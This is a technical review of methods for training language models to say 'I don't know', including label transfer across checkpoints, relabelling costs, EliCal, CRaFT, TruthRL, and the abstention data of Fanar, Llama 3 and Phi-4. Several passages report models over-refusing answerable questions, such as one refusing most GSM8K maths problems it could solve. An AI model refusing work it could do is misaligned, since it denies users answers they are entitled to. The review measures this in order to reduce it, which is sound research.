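Even the evidence that the record matters is weaker than it first appears. In the experiment with Llama and Qwen, the record always came from the model that answered the questions, so changing the model also changed the record. Predictors of Qwen were more accurate than predictors of Llama, but Qwen also gets more questions right, so always guessing "right" would have produced nearly the same difference.

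Xiao and colleagues also used their pooled predictor to decide when to withhold Llama3-70B's answers, which required no change to Llama itself. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, the predictor increased the share of questions answered by 30.0% over Llama's own confidence scores and by 10.8% over a predictor trained on a single model's record. A team with graded answers from several older models might get more from them by training such a predictor than by turning any one model's set into "I don't know" training data, though the answering model must generate each answer before the predictor can assess it.

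### How much private knowledge models have

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found a much larger advantage for self-prediction, though on a different task. They fine-tuned one model to predict details of its own behaviour, such as the second character of its answer to a prompt, and fine-tuned another model on the same information about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

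Their next experiment resembles the release of a new checkpoint. After GPT-4o learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 samples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%, although the extra training included no questions about itself. If abstention worked in the same way, a model that had learned to abstain according to its own knowledge might keep doing so after further training, even as that knowledge changed.

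But predicting whether an answer is correct differs from predicting its second character because, as Binder and colleagues point out, correctness depends on facts the model may not have as well as on what it writes. Their result was also limited to simple behaviours. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it, Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. According to *Would this change your answer?*, studies also conflict on whether models can predict how hints will affect their own answers.

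Ashuach and colleagues tested more directly whether models have private knowledge of their own correctness. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the end of a question, before any answer was produced. Across all questions, another model's state was usually about as informative as the answering model's own. The researchers suspected that this was because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so they looked separately at the questions that only one of the two models got right.

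On the factual questions in this group, the advantage was close to zero in a model's early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. It was also small. In a version of the test that added Qwen-3-32B, it averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC across layers on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, another set of factual questions.

The published figures imply that even the classifiers using a model's own state had an AUC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on these questions, barely better than chance. If fine-tuning can't extract much more from that state, correcting the labels borrowed from another model would fix the training examples on such questions but teach the model little about similar new questions. Fine-tuning may well do better, though, since Kapoor and colleagues found that updating the model itself beat training a classifier on its frozen states.

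The two sides of this dispute may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A model that is generally good at predicting correctness will do well on both its own answers and other models' answers. This general skill can hide a small advantage that a model has in predicting its own correctness, or be mistaken for one. Averaging the results for both models in a pair cancels the difference in skill between them. The table gives these averages for four pairs tested with the answer hidden, calculated from the published AUCs.

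| Pair | Test questions | Average AUC, each predicting itself | Average AUC, each predicting the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B from Kadavath and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.855 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.729 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.738 | 0.733 |

Self-prediction does better in all four pairs, by 0.005 to 0.013. None of the differences would be convincing alone, but together they are consistent with the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found. An advantage this small is a weaker reason to relabel a dataset than evidence that the old and new models miss different questions would be.

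### How often models miss the same questions

The three models that Ashuach and colleagues compared agreed on correctness for about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, but the rate varied between datasets. On 1,592 of about 10,000 HotpotQA questions (16%), one of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B was right and the other was wrong. Each pair of models differed in this way on 25% to 30% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

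Even when two models agree on 80% of questions, many of the labels on unknown questions can be wrong. Suppose each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and they are both right or both wrong on 80. Then both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and each is right alone on 10. If one model were trained on labels made for the other, 10 of the 70 questions it knows (14%) would be labeled with a refusal, and 10 of the 30 it doesn't know (33%) would be labeled with an answer.

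The problem can be worse for stronger models, because they have fewer unknown questions. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an old and a new model both answer 85 correctly, both miss 5, and each alone gets another 5 right. Labels made for the old model would be right for the new one on 90 questions, but half of the 10 questions the new model doesn't know would have an answer as the target instead of "I don't know". A team checking an old dataset should therefore look at agreement on the questions the new model misses, as well as overall agreement.

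Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models but instead measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices among the wrong options.

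More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. Unrelated models still shared many errors, so a lack of shared errors probably isn't why VeriFY's traces failed to transfer across families.

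Public descriptions of models don't always show which ones are similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and chose the same wrong option on more than 99% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Two models' graded answers are a better guide than their names to whether they can share labels.

Models can also choose the same wrong answers without missing all the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the best model missed 9.5% of the questions, while all 15 missed only 1.6%, so at least one other model was right on more than four-fifths of the questions the best model missed. Some of those right answers were probably lucky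 guesses, since there were 14 other models. Still, a high rate of identical wrong answers isn't enough to show that refusal labels made for one model will work for another.

In the same test, a majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. A pooled record therefore needs an answer key, because pooling ungraded answers would turn some shared mistakes into training targets. Xiao and colleagues trained their pooled predictor on graded answers.

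Models can also be confident in the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. GPT-4.1 and two of the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, chose the same wrong option significantly more often than expected by chance. The result for Opus 4.7, based on only 12 questions that both models missed, was not significant. Average confidence in the shared wrong answers was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. The sample is very small and the paper calls the analysis exploratory, but the results fit those of the larger studies.

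A model's internal state may not show which of its answers are wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases in which a model misjudged its own answer. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, classifiers trained to detect correct answers from the model's internal state often gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that it rejected. At least part of what looks like a model's private knowledge of whether an answer is right may therefore be its own judgement of that answer.

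When both models confidently give wrong answers to a question, the old label is still correct if it was based on a reference answer. Relabelling the question by the new model's self-consistency would wrongly mark it as known.

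## What relabeling a new checkpoint costs, and ways to do less of it

Researchers often give cost as a reason to avoid per-model labels. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) objects that R-Tuning and similar methods need a good deal of annotation for each model, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) calls large-scale correctness labelling expensive. But most of the human work goes into writing questions and reference answers, which a team has to do only once.

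### Which costs recur

For each new checkpoint, the team has to sample answers, grade them and fine-tune the model. Reusing existing labels saves only the sampling and grading, which are both automated, because the team still has to fine-tune the model.

A question pool becomes less useful as models improve, because better models miss fewer of its questions. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* trained on 10,000 TriviaQA examples, with four refusals for every answer, so it needed 8,000 unknown questions. A model that knew 90% of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions would leave only about 8,800. A team with a strong model may therefore need harder questions, whichever model supplies the labels.

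Labelling rules differ widely in how many answers they sample per question. Ni and colleagues built HonestyBench, which combines the training questions of five public datasets, including TriviaQA. For each question, it contains 21 answers from each of three models, 20 of them sampled and one generated without randomness. Wei and colleagues sample 256 answers per question and label a question unknown only if all of them are wrong. The table applies their rule to TriviaQA for comparison, though they used a different question set.

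| Labelling rule | Questions | Answers per question | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, on TriviaQA | 87,622 | 1 | 87,622 |
| Ten samples, on TriviaQA | 87,622 | 10 | 876,220 |
| HonestyBench | 567,647 | 21 | 11,920,587 |
| 256 samples, on TriviaQA | 87,622 | 256 | 22,431,232 |

### From answers to GPU-hours

Suppose a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters writes 30 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Suppose also that a rented GPU costs $3 an hour and generates 5,000 tokens a second by handling many questions at once. These are round numbers assumed for illustration. Sampling ten answers to every TriviaQA question would then take about 1.5 GPU-hours and cost about $4, while HonestyBench would take about 20 GPU-hours and cost $60 per model. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the TriviaQA answers would cost less than $50.

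Answer length matters more. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens before each answer, the same ten samples would take about 97 GPU-hours and cost about $290. A model ten times larger would increase both figures roughly tenfold. Sampling from a large reasoning model could therefore cost thousands of dollars per checkpoint. That is small compared with the cost of training such a model, but not negligible for an outside team.

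Sampling 876,220 answers would take about a third as much computation as Cheng and colleagues' full fine-tuning run, if they used all 87,622 questions. They trained for up to ten passes, and training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so ten passes would take as much computation as reading about 2.6 million examples.

But sampling takes more computation than training when a team selects a small training set from a large pool. The run in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* made three passes through 10,000 examples, which takes as much computation as reading 90,000 examples. Its method twice samples ten answers to every question in the pool, for a total of about 1.75 million answers. That takes roughly 19 times as much computation as the training. Both comparisons probably understate the time spent sampling, because GPUs work less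 efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

### Grading can cost more than sampling

Checking whether an answer contains the reference takes a program almost no compute, but HonestyBench uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model over four times the size of the smallest one it grades. This judge compares all 21 answers with the reference, then checks whether each of the 20 samples agrees with the remaining answer. That makes 41 judgments per question, or about 23 million per model. The judgments are probably short, but the larger model has to read the question and the text it is comparing each time, so grading may well have taken more compute than sampling.

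Cheaper grading can lead to more unnecessary refusals. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* trained the same model on labels from three graders, then measured how often it added its "I don't know" token to a correct answer on SciQ. The rate was 19.0% with exact-match labels, 11.0% with word-overlap labels and 3.7% with labels from a language-model judge. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because it also scored the test, but the gap is large. A sensible compromise would be to accept answers that match the reference exactly and send only the rest to a judge.

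The team can also sample fewer answers without changing any labels. With a known threshold of 1.0, one wrong answer makes a question unknown, so sampling can stop there. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, about 45% of the test questions met this threshold and would still need all ten samples. If the model got all the remaining questions wrong on the first try, the average would fall from ten answers per question to about five. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the model gets some questions right several times before it gets one wrong.

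Before relabelling everything, a team can check a random sample of 1,000 questions. At ten answers per question, this takes 10,000 answers, just over 1% of the number needed to relabel all of TriviaQA. If 20% of the labels had changed since the previous checkpoint, the team could estimate that share to within about 2.5 percentage points. The team should also label the same questions twice with the new checkpoint, to see how many labels change through sampling noise alone.

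### EliCal and the 1,000 labels

Ni and colleagues propose EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration), which uses far fewer correctness labels. It trains a predictor to estimate, from the question alone, how likely the model is to answer correctly. A system can then refuse to answer when the estimate falls below a chosen cutoff.

The model's original weights stay fixed. The researchers add a small set of trainable weights and an output that converts the model's internal state at the end of the question into a confidence score. Training then has two stages:

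1. For all 567,647 questions, the target is self-consistency, measured as the share of the 20 sampled answers that agree with the answer generated without randomness. This requires no reference answers.
2. Training continues on 1,000 questions, and the target becomes sampled correctness. This stage corrects the confidence score where the model's answers are consistent but wrong.

Both stages minimise the squared difference between the predicted score and its target. The table shows the average AUC on new questions from the five training datasets.

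| Method | Questions with correctness labels | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, no training | 0 | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Correctness training only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.745 | 0.749 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.833 | 0.795 |
| Correctness training only | 567,647 | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.833 |

Ni and colleagues report that EliCal achieves about 98% of the full result with 1,000 labels. That is true for Qwen2.5-7B (0.844 / 0.862), but the figure for Llama3-8B is 95.5%. Random guessing would already score 0.5. Measured from that baseline, EliCal achieves about 95% of the full improvement for Qwen2.5-7B and 89% for Llama3-8B. It is still far better than training on 1,000 correctness labels alone.

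EliCal saves almost no work for a team relabelling an existing pool, though, because the pool already has reference answers and the first stage still requires sampling the new model's answers to every question. Checking whether 20 samples agree with another answer takes about as many judgments as checking them against a reference. Once it has the samples, the team might as well grade them all and train on the full set of correctness labels.

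EliCal is more useful when nobody has written reference answers, as with a large collection of user questions. It also did better than correctness training alone on MMLU, whose multiple-choice format differs from the training questions, even when correctness training used all 567,647 labels. The self-consistency stage may therefore be worth including even when it doesn't save money.

A more practical way to reduce the work is to draw fewer samples in the first stage. EliCal's AUC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.844 with either 20 samples per question or two. Using two samples, plus the answer they are compared with, cuts the total number of generated answers by 86%, to about 1.7 million. Two samples give a noisy target for each question, but the predictor can probably tolerate the noise because it learns from hundreds of thousands of targets. The result doesn't show that two samples are enough to decide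 which individual questions should get a refusal.

A team would save much more work if it could reuse the first stage on a new checkpoint. It could attach the old add-on weights to the next fine-tuned version of the same base model and repeat only the second stage, which would take 21,000 answers instead of 11.9 million. The published results don't show whether this works, because the add-ons were trained separately for each model. As with the pooled predictor that needed a graded 5% sample to adjust to TriviaQA, a small set of new labels might correct the probabilities without improving the ranking of questions.

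### Labels that go out of date during fine-tuning

Even a model's own labels can go out of date, because fine-tuning may teach it the answer to a question it is being trained to refuse. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* gives the example of a question about how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The model's answer is one at first, but it later favours the correct answer, three.

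The paper's method, CRaFT, tries to identify these questions in advance. The researchers first measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. They then fine-tune a copy on about 1,000 questions that the original already answers correctly almost every time. This "rehearsal" should add no new facts, so changes on other questions indicate the effect of fine-tuning itself. Next, they test the copy on the whole pool and discard unknown questions on which it has improved. Finally, they fine-tune the original model on the remaining known questions with the most certain answers and the remaining unknown questions with the least certain answers.

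The paper is inconsistent about unknown questions where the correctness of the model's answers doesn't change after rehearsal. Its algorithm discards them, while a figure caption describes discarding only those where the answers improve. Keeping the unchanged questions makes more sense, because a question the model always gets wrong, before and after rehearsal, is the clearest candidate for a refusal.

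*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* reports these shifts for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On MMLU, 5,175 of 14,042 questions started with a correctness below 0.5, and 3,571 of them (69%) improved after rehearsal on 1,000 examples. On TriviaQA, 42,457 questions started below 0.5, and 5,034 of them (12%) improved. With 8,000 rehearsal examples, 9,553 of the TriviaQA questions (23%) improved.

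These counts include even tiny improvements, so they don't show how many labels should have changed. On MMLU, correctness is the probability the model assigns to the right option, and a rise from 5% to 10% counts even though the model would probably still get the question wrong. Most of the low probabilities rose, but only about 13% of those that started at 50% or above did. This could happen if rehearsal simply made the model less confident.

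Sampling noise could account for many of the improvements on TriviaQA. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly each time, a second batch of ten answers has about a 39% chance of containing more correct answers than the first. Better evidence of stale labels would be the number of questions that crossed the known threshold, compared with the number that cross it when the unchanged model is retested.

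The effect of filtering on the trained models is more informative. The researchers scored each model with C − W × (C₀ / W₀), where C and W are the model's percentages of correct and wrong answers, and C₀ and W₀ are the original model's percentages. The original model scores zero, as does a model that refuses every question. The table compares CRaFT with a version that leaves out the rehearsal step but still selects questions by certainty.

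| Model and test | Correct / wrong, no rehearsal | Correct / wrong, CRaFT | Score, no rehearsal | Score, CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, MMLU | 39.7 / 31.0 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 57.5 / 15.3 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, TriviaQA | 45.2 / 20.5 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 49.1 / 18.0 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 12.8 | 21.5 |

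Rehearsal improved the score in three of the four cases, but in those three the models also gave fewer correct answers, even though the step is intended to reduce over-refusal. The extra refusals were still better than random. If Llama-2-7b-chat's extra refusals on TriviaQA had been random, it would have answered about 35% of the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly. The CRaFT version answered 38.5% correctly and 12.9% incorrectly. Removing questions that the model is starting to learn may therefore leave clearer examples of what it doesn't know, even if doing so doesn't make the model less cautious.

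The extra step takes a lot of compute because it requires answering every question in the pool a second time. The rehearsal training itself can be very short. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 23.2 with 200 rehearsal examples and 23.3 with 1,000.

### A token that needs no labels

Another approach avoids separate labels by calculating the training target from the model's current predictions at every step. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) add an "I don't know" token to the model's vocabulary and continue its pretraining on ordinary text. When the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, the target assigns part of the probability to the new token.

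Let p(correct) be the probability of the token that actually comes next and p(top) the highest probability given to any token. The share of the target that moves to the new token is

λ = Π × (1 − p(correct) / p(top)),

where Π is a limit that the researchers set to 0.5. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one leads with 0.4, λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The loss is then −0.625 log p(correct) − 0.375 log p(IDK), where p(IDK) is the probability of the new token. The model thus learns the correct token and a way to express doubt at the same time. If the correct token is already in the lead, λ is zero and a separate penalty discourages use of the new token.

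λ changes with the model's predictions, so the target can't go out of date the way a stored refusal can. When the model learns a fact, "I don't know" stops getting extra credit.

Training Mistral-7B this way left its share of correct answers unchanged at 52.0% on TriviaQA questions rewritten as sentences to complete. Its precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, so wrong answers fell from 48% of the questions to about 20%. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure entities, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but correct answers fell from 35.5% to 20.5%.

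A method that needs no training came close on TriviaQA. It sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and abstained unless more than half fell into one group. It answered 52.5% of questions correctly with a precision of 68.5%, but it has to sample repeatedly for every question a user asks.

The token method needs no question pool, reference answers or grader, but it does need about a billion tokens of further training for each model. By the same rough count as before, that training takes over a hundred times as much computation as sampling 876,220 short TriviaQA answers. Cohen and colleagues list this expense as a limitation. For a team that has a question pool and only wants to avoid relabelling it, the method isn't worth the money. A developer who already plans more pretraining could include the new objective in that run.

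The method also treats every wrong prediction as a possible sign of ignorance, though many sentences can continue in several reasonable ways. Cohen and colleagues found that the token was likely to appear in long texts, so they ignored it when testing summarisation. They suggest applying the objective only to selected tokens, such as names. Training was unstable in the two smallest models they tried (70 million and 160 million parameters), and those models' share of correct answers collapsed. Their main results come from models tested straight after this training, so a developer would still need to check whether the behaviour survives later fine-tuning.

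### Reinforcement learning as continuous relabelling

In reinforcement learning, the model's latest answers determine whether training makes refusals more likely. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, it samples a group of responses, then makes those that score above the group average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, two refusals and four wrong answers. The average reward is (2 − 4) / 8 = −0.25, so the refusals, which earn 0, are above average and training encourages them. If the model later gives five correct answers, one refusal and two wrong answers, the average is 0.375 and training discourages the refusal. In effect, the question has changed from unknown to known without anyone relabelling it.

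The reward also sets the equivalent of a threshold for counting a question as known. If the chance of a correct answer is p, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so refusing earns more points when p is below 0.5. Wei and colleagues tried two other rewards for refusal with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model also received retrieved web pages for these questions.

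| Reward for refusing | Refusing pays if the chance of being right is below | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

A team can therefore choose how cautious the model should be, but has to retrain the model if it changes the reward. Wei and colleagues contrast their approach with RLCR (2026), in which the model always answers and also states its confidence, c. The reward in RLCR is y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets the highest expected reward when c equals its true chance of being right, so a team could choose or change its cutoff for refusals after training.

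TruthRL performed much better than training on fixed labels. Without retrieved pages, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct trained with TruthRL answered an average of 31.0% of questions correctly and 20.5% wrongly across four datasets. With the researchers' version of R-Tuning, which used labels from the model's own 256 samples, it answered 19.9% correctly and 33.5% wrongly. The researchers' main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the R-Tuning model scored worse than a model that refused every question would.

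Fixed labels also made the model refuse far too often on an unrelated task. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning version refused 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although the original model solved 83.0% of them. The TruthRL version refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Matching the labels to the model isn't enough to stop it from refusing questions it could answer in other subjects.

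Wei and colleagues also tested whether fixed labels could improve the reinforcement learning. For questions marked unknown beforehand, they gave 1 point for a refusal and −1 for anything else. With retrieved pages, their average main score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. The rule would penalise a correct answer that the model learned during training, but the drop is small enough that it could also be chance.

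Periodic relabelling gave mixed results with a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, where refusals are preferred for questions the model doesn't know the answer to. The average score was −10.1 with one fixed set of pairs. It reached 12.6 after three rounds of training with new pairs, but fell to −2.0 after a fourth. The new pairs may not explain all of the early improvement, because each round also added training.

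TruthRL still needs a question pool, reference answers and a good grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with simple rules, the trained model refused about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. Goldberg pointed out that the new model must also refuse occasionally before training starts. All the main prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, so the trained model may depend on that instruction.

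Reinforcement learning still requires many sampled answers. With groups of eight, one pass through TriviaQA would require about 700,000 answers, nearly as many as labelling with ten samples per question, and each would also need grading and a training update. Wei and colleagues used eight Nvidia H100 GPUs but don't report how long the runs took. For a developer who already uses reinforcement learning on graded factual questions, scoring refusals separately should take little extra work. For a team with only an old dataset and a fine-tuning script, relabelling would take less work than reinforcement learning.

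## What developers report doing for released models

Technical reports show which practice developers chose, but they seldom test the choice, and none of the reports below compares a model trained on its own refusal labels with the same model trained on another model's. Developers also usually change the pretraining data, fine-tuning data and preference training between releases, so a drop in wrong answers could come from any of these. The reports are still relevant because a developer with several generations of models has a practical reason to reuse old labels if that works. In all the reports that describe refusal data in detail, developers used answers from the model they were training, though often from an earlier stage of it.

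### Labels from an intermediate checkpoint

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute built Fanar-27B, an Arabic and English model. The team continued the pretraining of Google's Gemma-3-27B and then fine-tuned the result.

Partway through fine-tuning, the team put open-domain questions to an intermediate checkpoint and looked for made-up answers. If a whole response was made up, the team used an abstention such as "I don't know" as the new training target. If only part of it was, the team rewrote the response with a warning that directed users to reliable sources. It then retrained the model on the enlarged dataset. Unlike answers to short trivia questions, long answers can be partly right, and a refusal would discard the correct part.

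The team also trained the model on written self-checks like those in VeriFY, which several of the same researchers developed. The answers for these also came from an intermediate checkpoint.

The released model is a later version of the checkpoint that supplied the labels. After the abstention training, the team trained the model on long texts, fine-tuned it again to restore its short-form skills, and then did preference training on 280,000 pairs of better and worse responses. They then averaged the weights of three checkpoints, two from preference training and one fine-tuned for reasoning. Each step could change which questions the model gets right, so the labels are slightly out of date. The learning rate never exceeded 0.000001 in these stages, so the model's knowledge probably changed little.

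It is unclear whether the team had an older abstention set and decided against relying on it, because the later report is inconsistent about how the first generation handled unknown facts. *Fanar* (2025) describes a model from that generation built on Gemma-2-9B. A table in the later report lists "knowledge probing", the team's name for this kind of labelling, as the first generation's method, but the text lists it among the capabilities that the Gemma-2 model lacked.

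Abbas and colleagues don't report how many abstention examples they used or how error rates changed. The nearest available comparison is with Gemma-3-27B-it, Google's fine-tuned version of the same base model. On safety tests where higher scores are better, Fanar-27B scored 59.5 for hallucination and Gemma scored 58.3. Their over-refusal scores were almost identical, at 94.7 and 94.6. The abstention training may have done little, or it may have offset made-up answers that the rest of the training encouraged. Fanar's fine-tuning data contained about four million examples, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

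### Knowledge probing in Llama 3

Meta described an earlier form of knowledge probing in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3 gets a passage from its pretraining data and writes a factual question about it. It then answers the question several times and rates how informative the answers are. If they are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training target. The informativeness check presumably excludes vague replies, which don't need replacing because they make no false claim.

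This procedure keeps a team from running short of questions when a strong model already knows most of TriviaQA. It draws new questions for each model from the pretraining text and checks the answers against that text. Because the text can be wrong, Meta also collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Meta's description of the method doesn't give the number of refusals or compare error rates before and after its use.

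The description also uses the name "Llama 3" for every role, but Meta released the model in several sizes, so it is unclear whether one size labelled the data for the others. If it did, this would be a large-scale case of borrowed labels. In *HalluLens*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 83% of a set of answerable factual questions, while the 405-billion-parameter version refused 57%. If the imitation argument is right, a small model trained on a much larger model's labels would refuse too rarely. The 8B model's high refusal rate is therefore evidence for separate labels, but weak evidence, because many other things affect refusal rates.

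When the 8B model did answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 81% for Mistral 7B. This is consistent with successful abstention training, but the model refused so often that, by the published rates, it answered only about 9% of all the questions correctly. *HalluLens* counts all the model's refusals as false refusals, although many may have been justified. The test also can't separate the effect of knowledge probing from that of the rest of Meta's training.

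### Knowledge probing on eight other checkpoints

Altinisik and colleagues report before-and-after figures, which Meta's description lacks. They applied their simplified version, which labels each TriviaQA training question from a single sampled answer, to eight released models. The table shows percentages of all TriviaQA test questions, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Correct answers lost per ten wrong ones avoided |
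|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5 | 46.6 | 40.8 | 13.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 | 64.3 | 22.0 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.1 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 | 62.4 | 23.1 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 | 33.5 | 40.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 52.9 | 32.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5 | 54.3 | 21.4 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 70.2 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 18.3 |

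Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but its share of correct answers also fell by at least nine percentage points. These labels all came from the model being trained, so relabelling for each checkpoint doesn't prevent heavy over-refusal. If a new model refuses too much after training on an old dataset, the old labels may not be the cause.

The larger model in each family generally lost more correct answers for each error avoided, because it made fewer errors to begin with, though Qwen is a slight exception. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, losing almost two correct answers for each wrong one it avoided. Its extra refusals were still better than random refusals, which would have left it with about 67% correct and 12.5% wrong. But for Gemma-2-9B, which started with similar accuracy, the improvement over random refusals was about three times as large. Perhaps Meta's own training had already taught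 Llama to refuse the questions where its ignorance was easiest to detect. Before the new training, the two Llama models abstained on 5.3% and 15.2% of the questions, while none of the others abstained on more than 4%.

The losses were larger on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, which the models hadn't trained on, Gemma-2-9B's correct answers fell from 37.0% to 15.7% and its wrong answers from 46.7% to 8.5%. Qwen2.5-3B attempted only about one question in ten.

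Meta's own version of knowledge probing may well over-refuse less. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a single sample will mark it for refusal 30% of the time. Requiring five wrong samples out of five would reduce that to about 0.2%. Meta's rule requires consistent errors, so it should mark few of the questions that the model often gets right. Altinisik and colleagues also had less reason to tune knowledge probing, because they were using it as a baseline for their own method.

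### Phi-4's mixture of labels

Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a combination of per-model labels and generic unanswerable questions. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the model would almost never admit ignorance without this training. For example, it would invent a plausible answer if a user asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player.

The researchers ran Phi-4 several times on each of a set of trivia questions from TriviaQA and similar sources to estimate its chance of answering correctly. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer and a refusal, along with an unanswerable variant of the question and a refusal for that variant. For example, it might turn a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic into one about an Edgar Greenwood. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to write serious-sounding questions without obviously fictional details, which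 should make it harder for a model to learn only to spot strange names.

Phi-4's own results decided which of these texts became training examples.

| Base Phi-4's answers to the question | Fine-tuning target | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal |
| Usually correct, sometimes wrong | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal; refusal over wrong answer |
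| Usually wrong, sometimes correct | Refusal | Correct answer over refusal; refusal over wrong answer |
| Always wrong | Refusal | Refusal over wrong answer |

For the unanswerable variants, the fine-tuning target was always a refusal.

GPT-4o therefore supplied the wording and Phi-4 supplied the labels. GPT-4o can correctly answer many questions that Phi-4 can't, but its correct answers became fine-tuning targets only where Phi-4 was usually right already. This avoids most of the problem raised by the imitation argument. A team that saved all the GPT-4o texts could also relabel the set for a new model without rewriting anything.

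The preference pairs put a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer, the same order as TruthRL's rewards. They contained only the first five tokens of each response, which is often enough to show whether it is an answer or a refusal. The preferences are right for any model, and only the selection of pairs depends on Phi-4. An old set of pairs might therefore suit a new model better than an old set of fixed refusals would. But if Phi-4 always got a question wrong, the only pair for that question would favour refusing, which could harm a successor that knew the answer. The Phi-4 Technical Report doesn't test this kind of reuse.

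As with Fanar, the researchers took the labels from an earlier stage of the model. They used base Phi-4's results to choose the preference pairs, although by then they had fine-tuned the model on about 8 billion tokens of other data. The second of two preference rounds included 43,842 pairs for unknown facts and safety combined, about 5% of that round's total. The report doesn't give separate counts.

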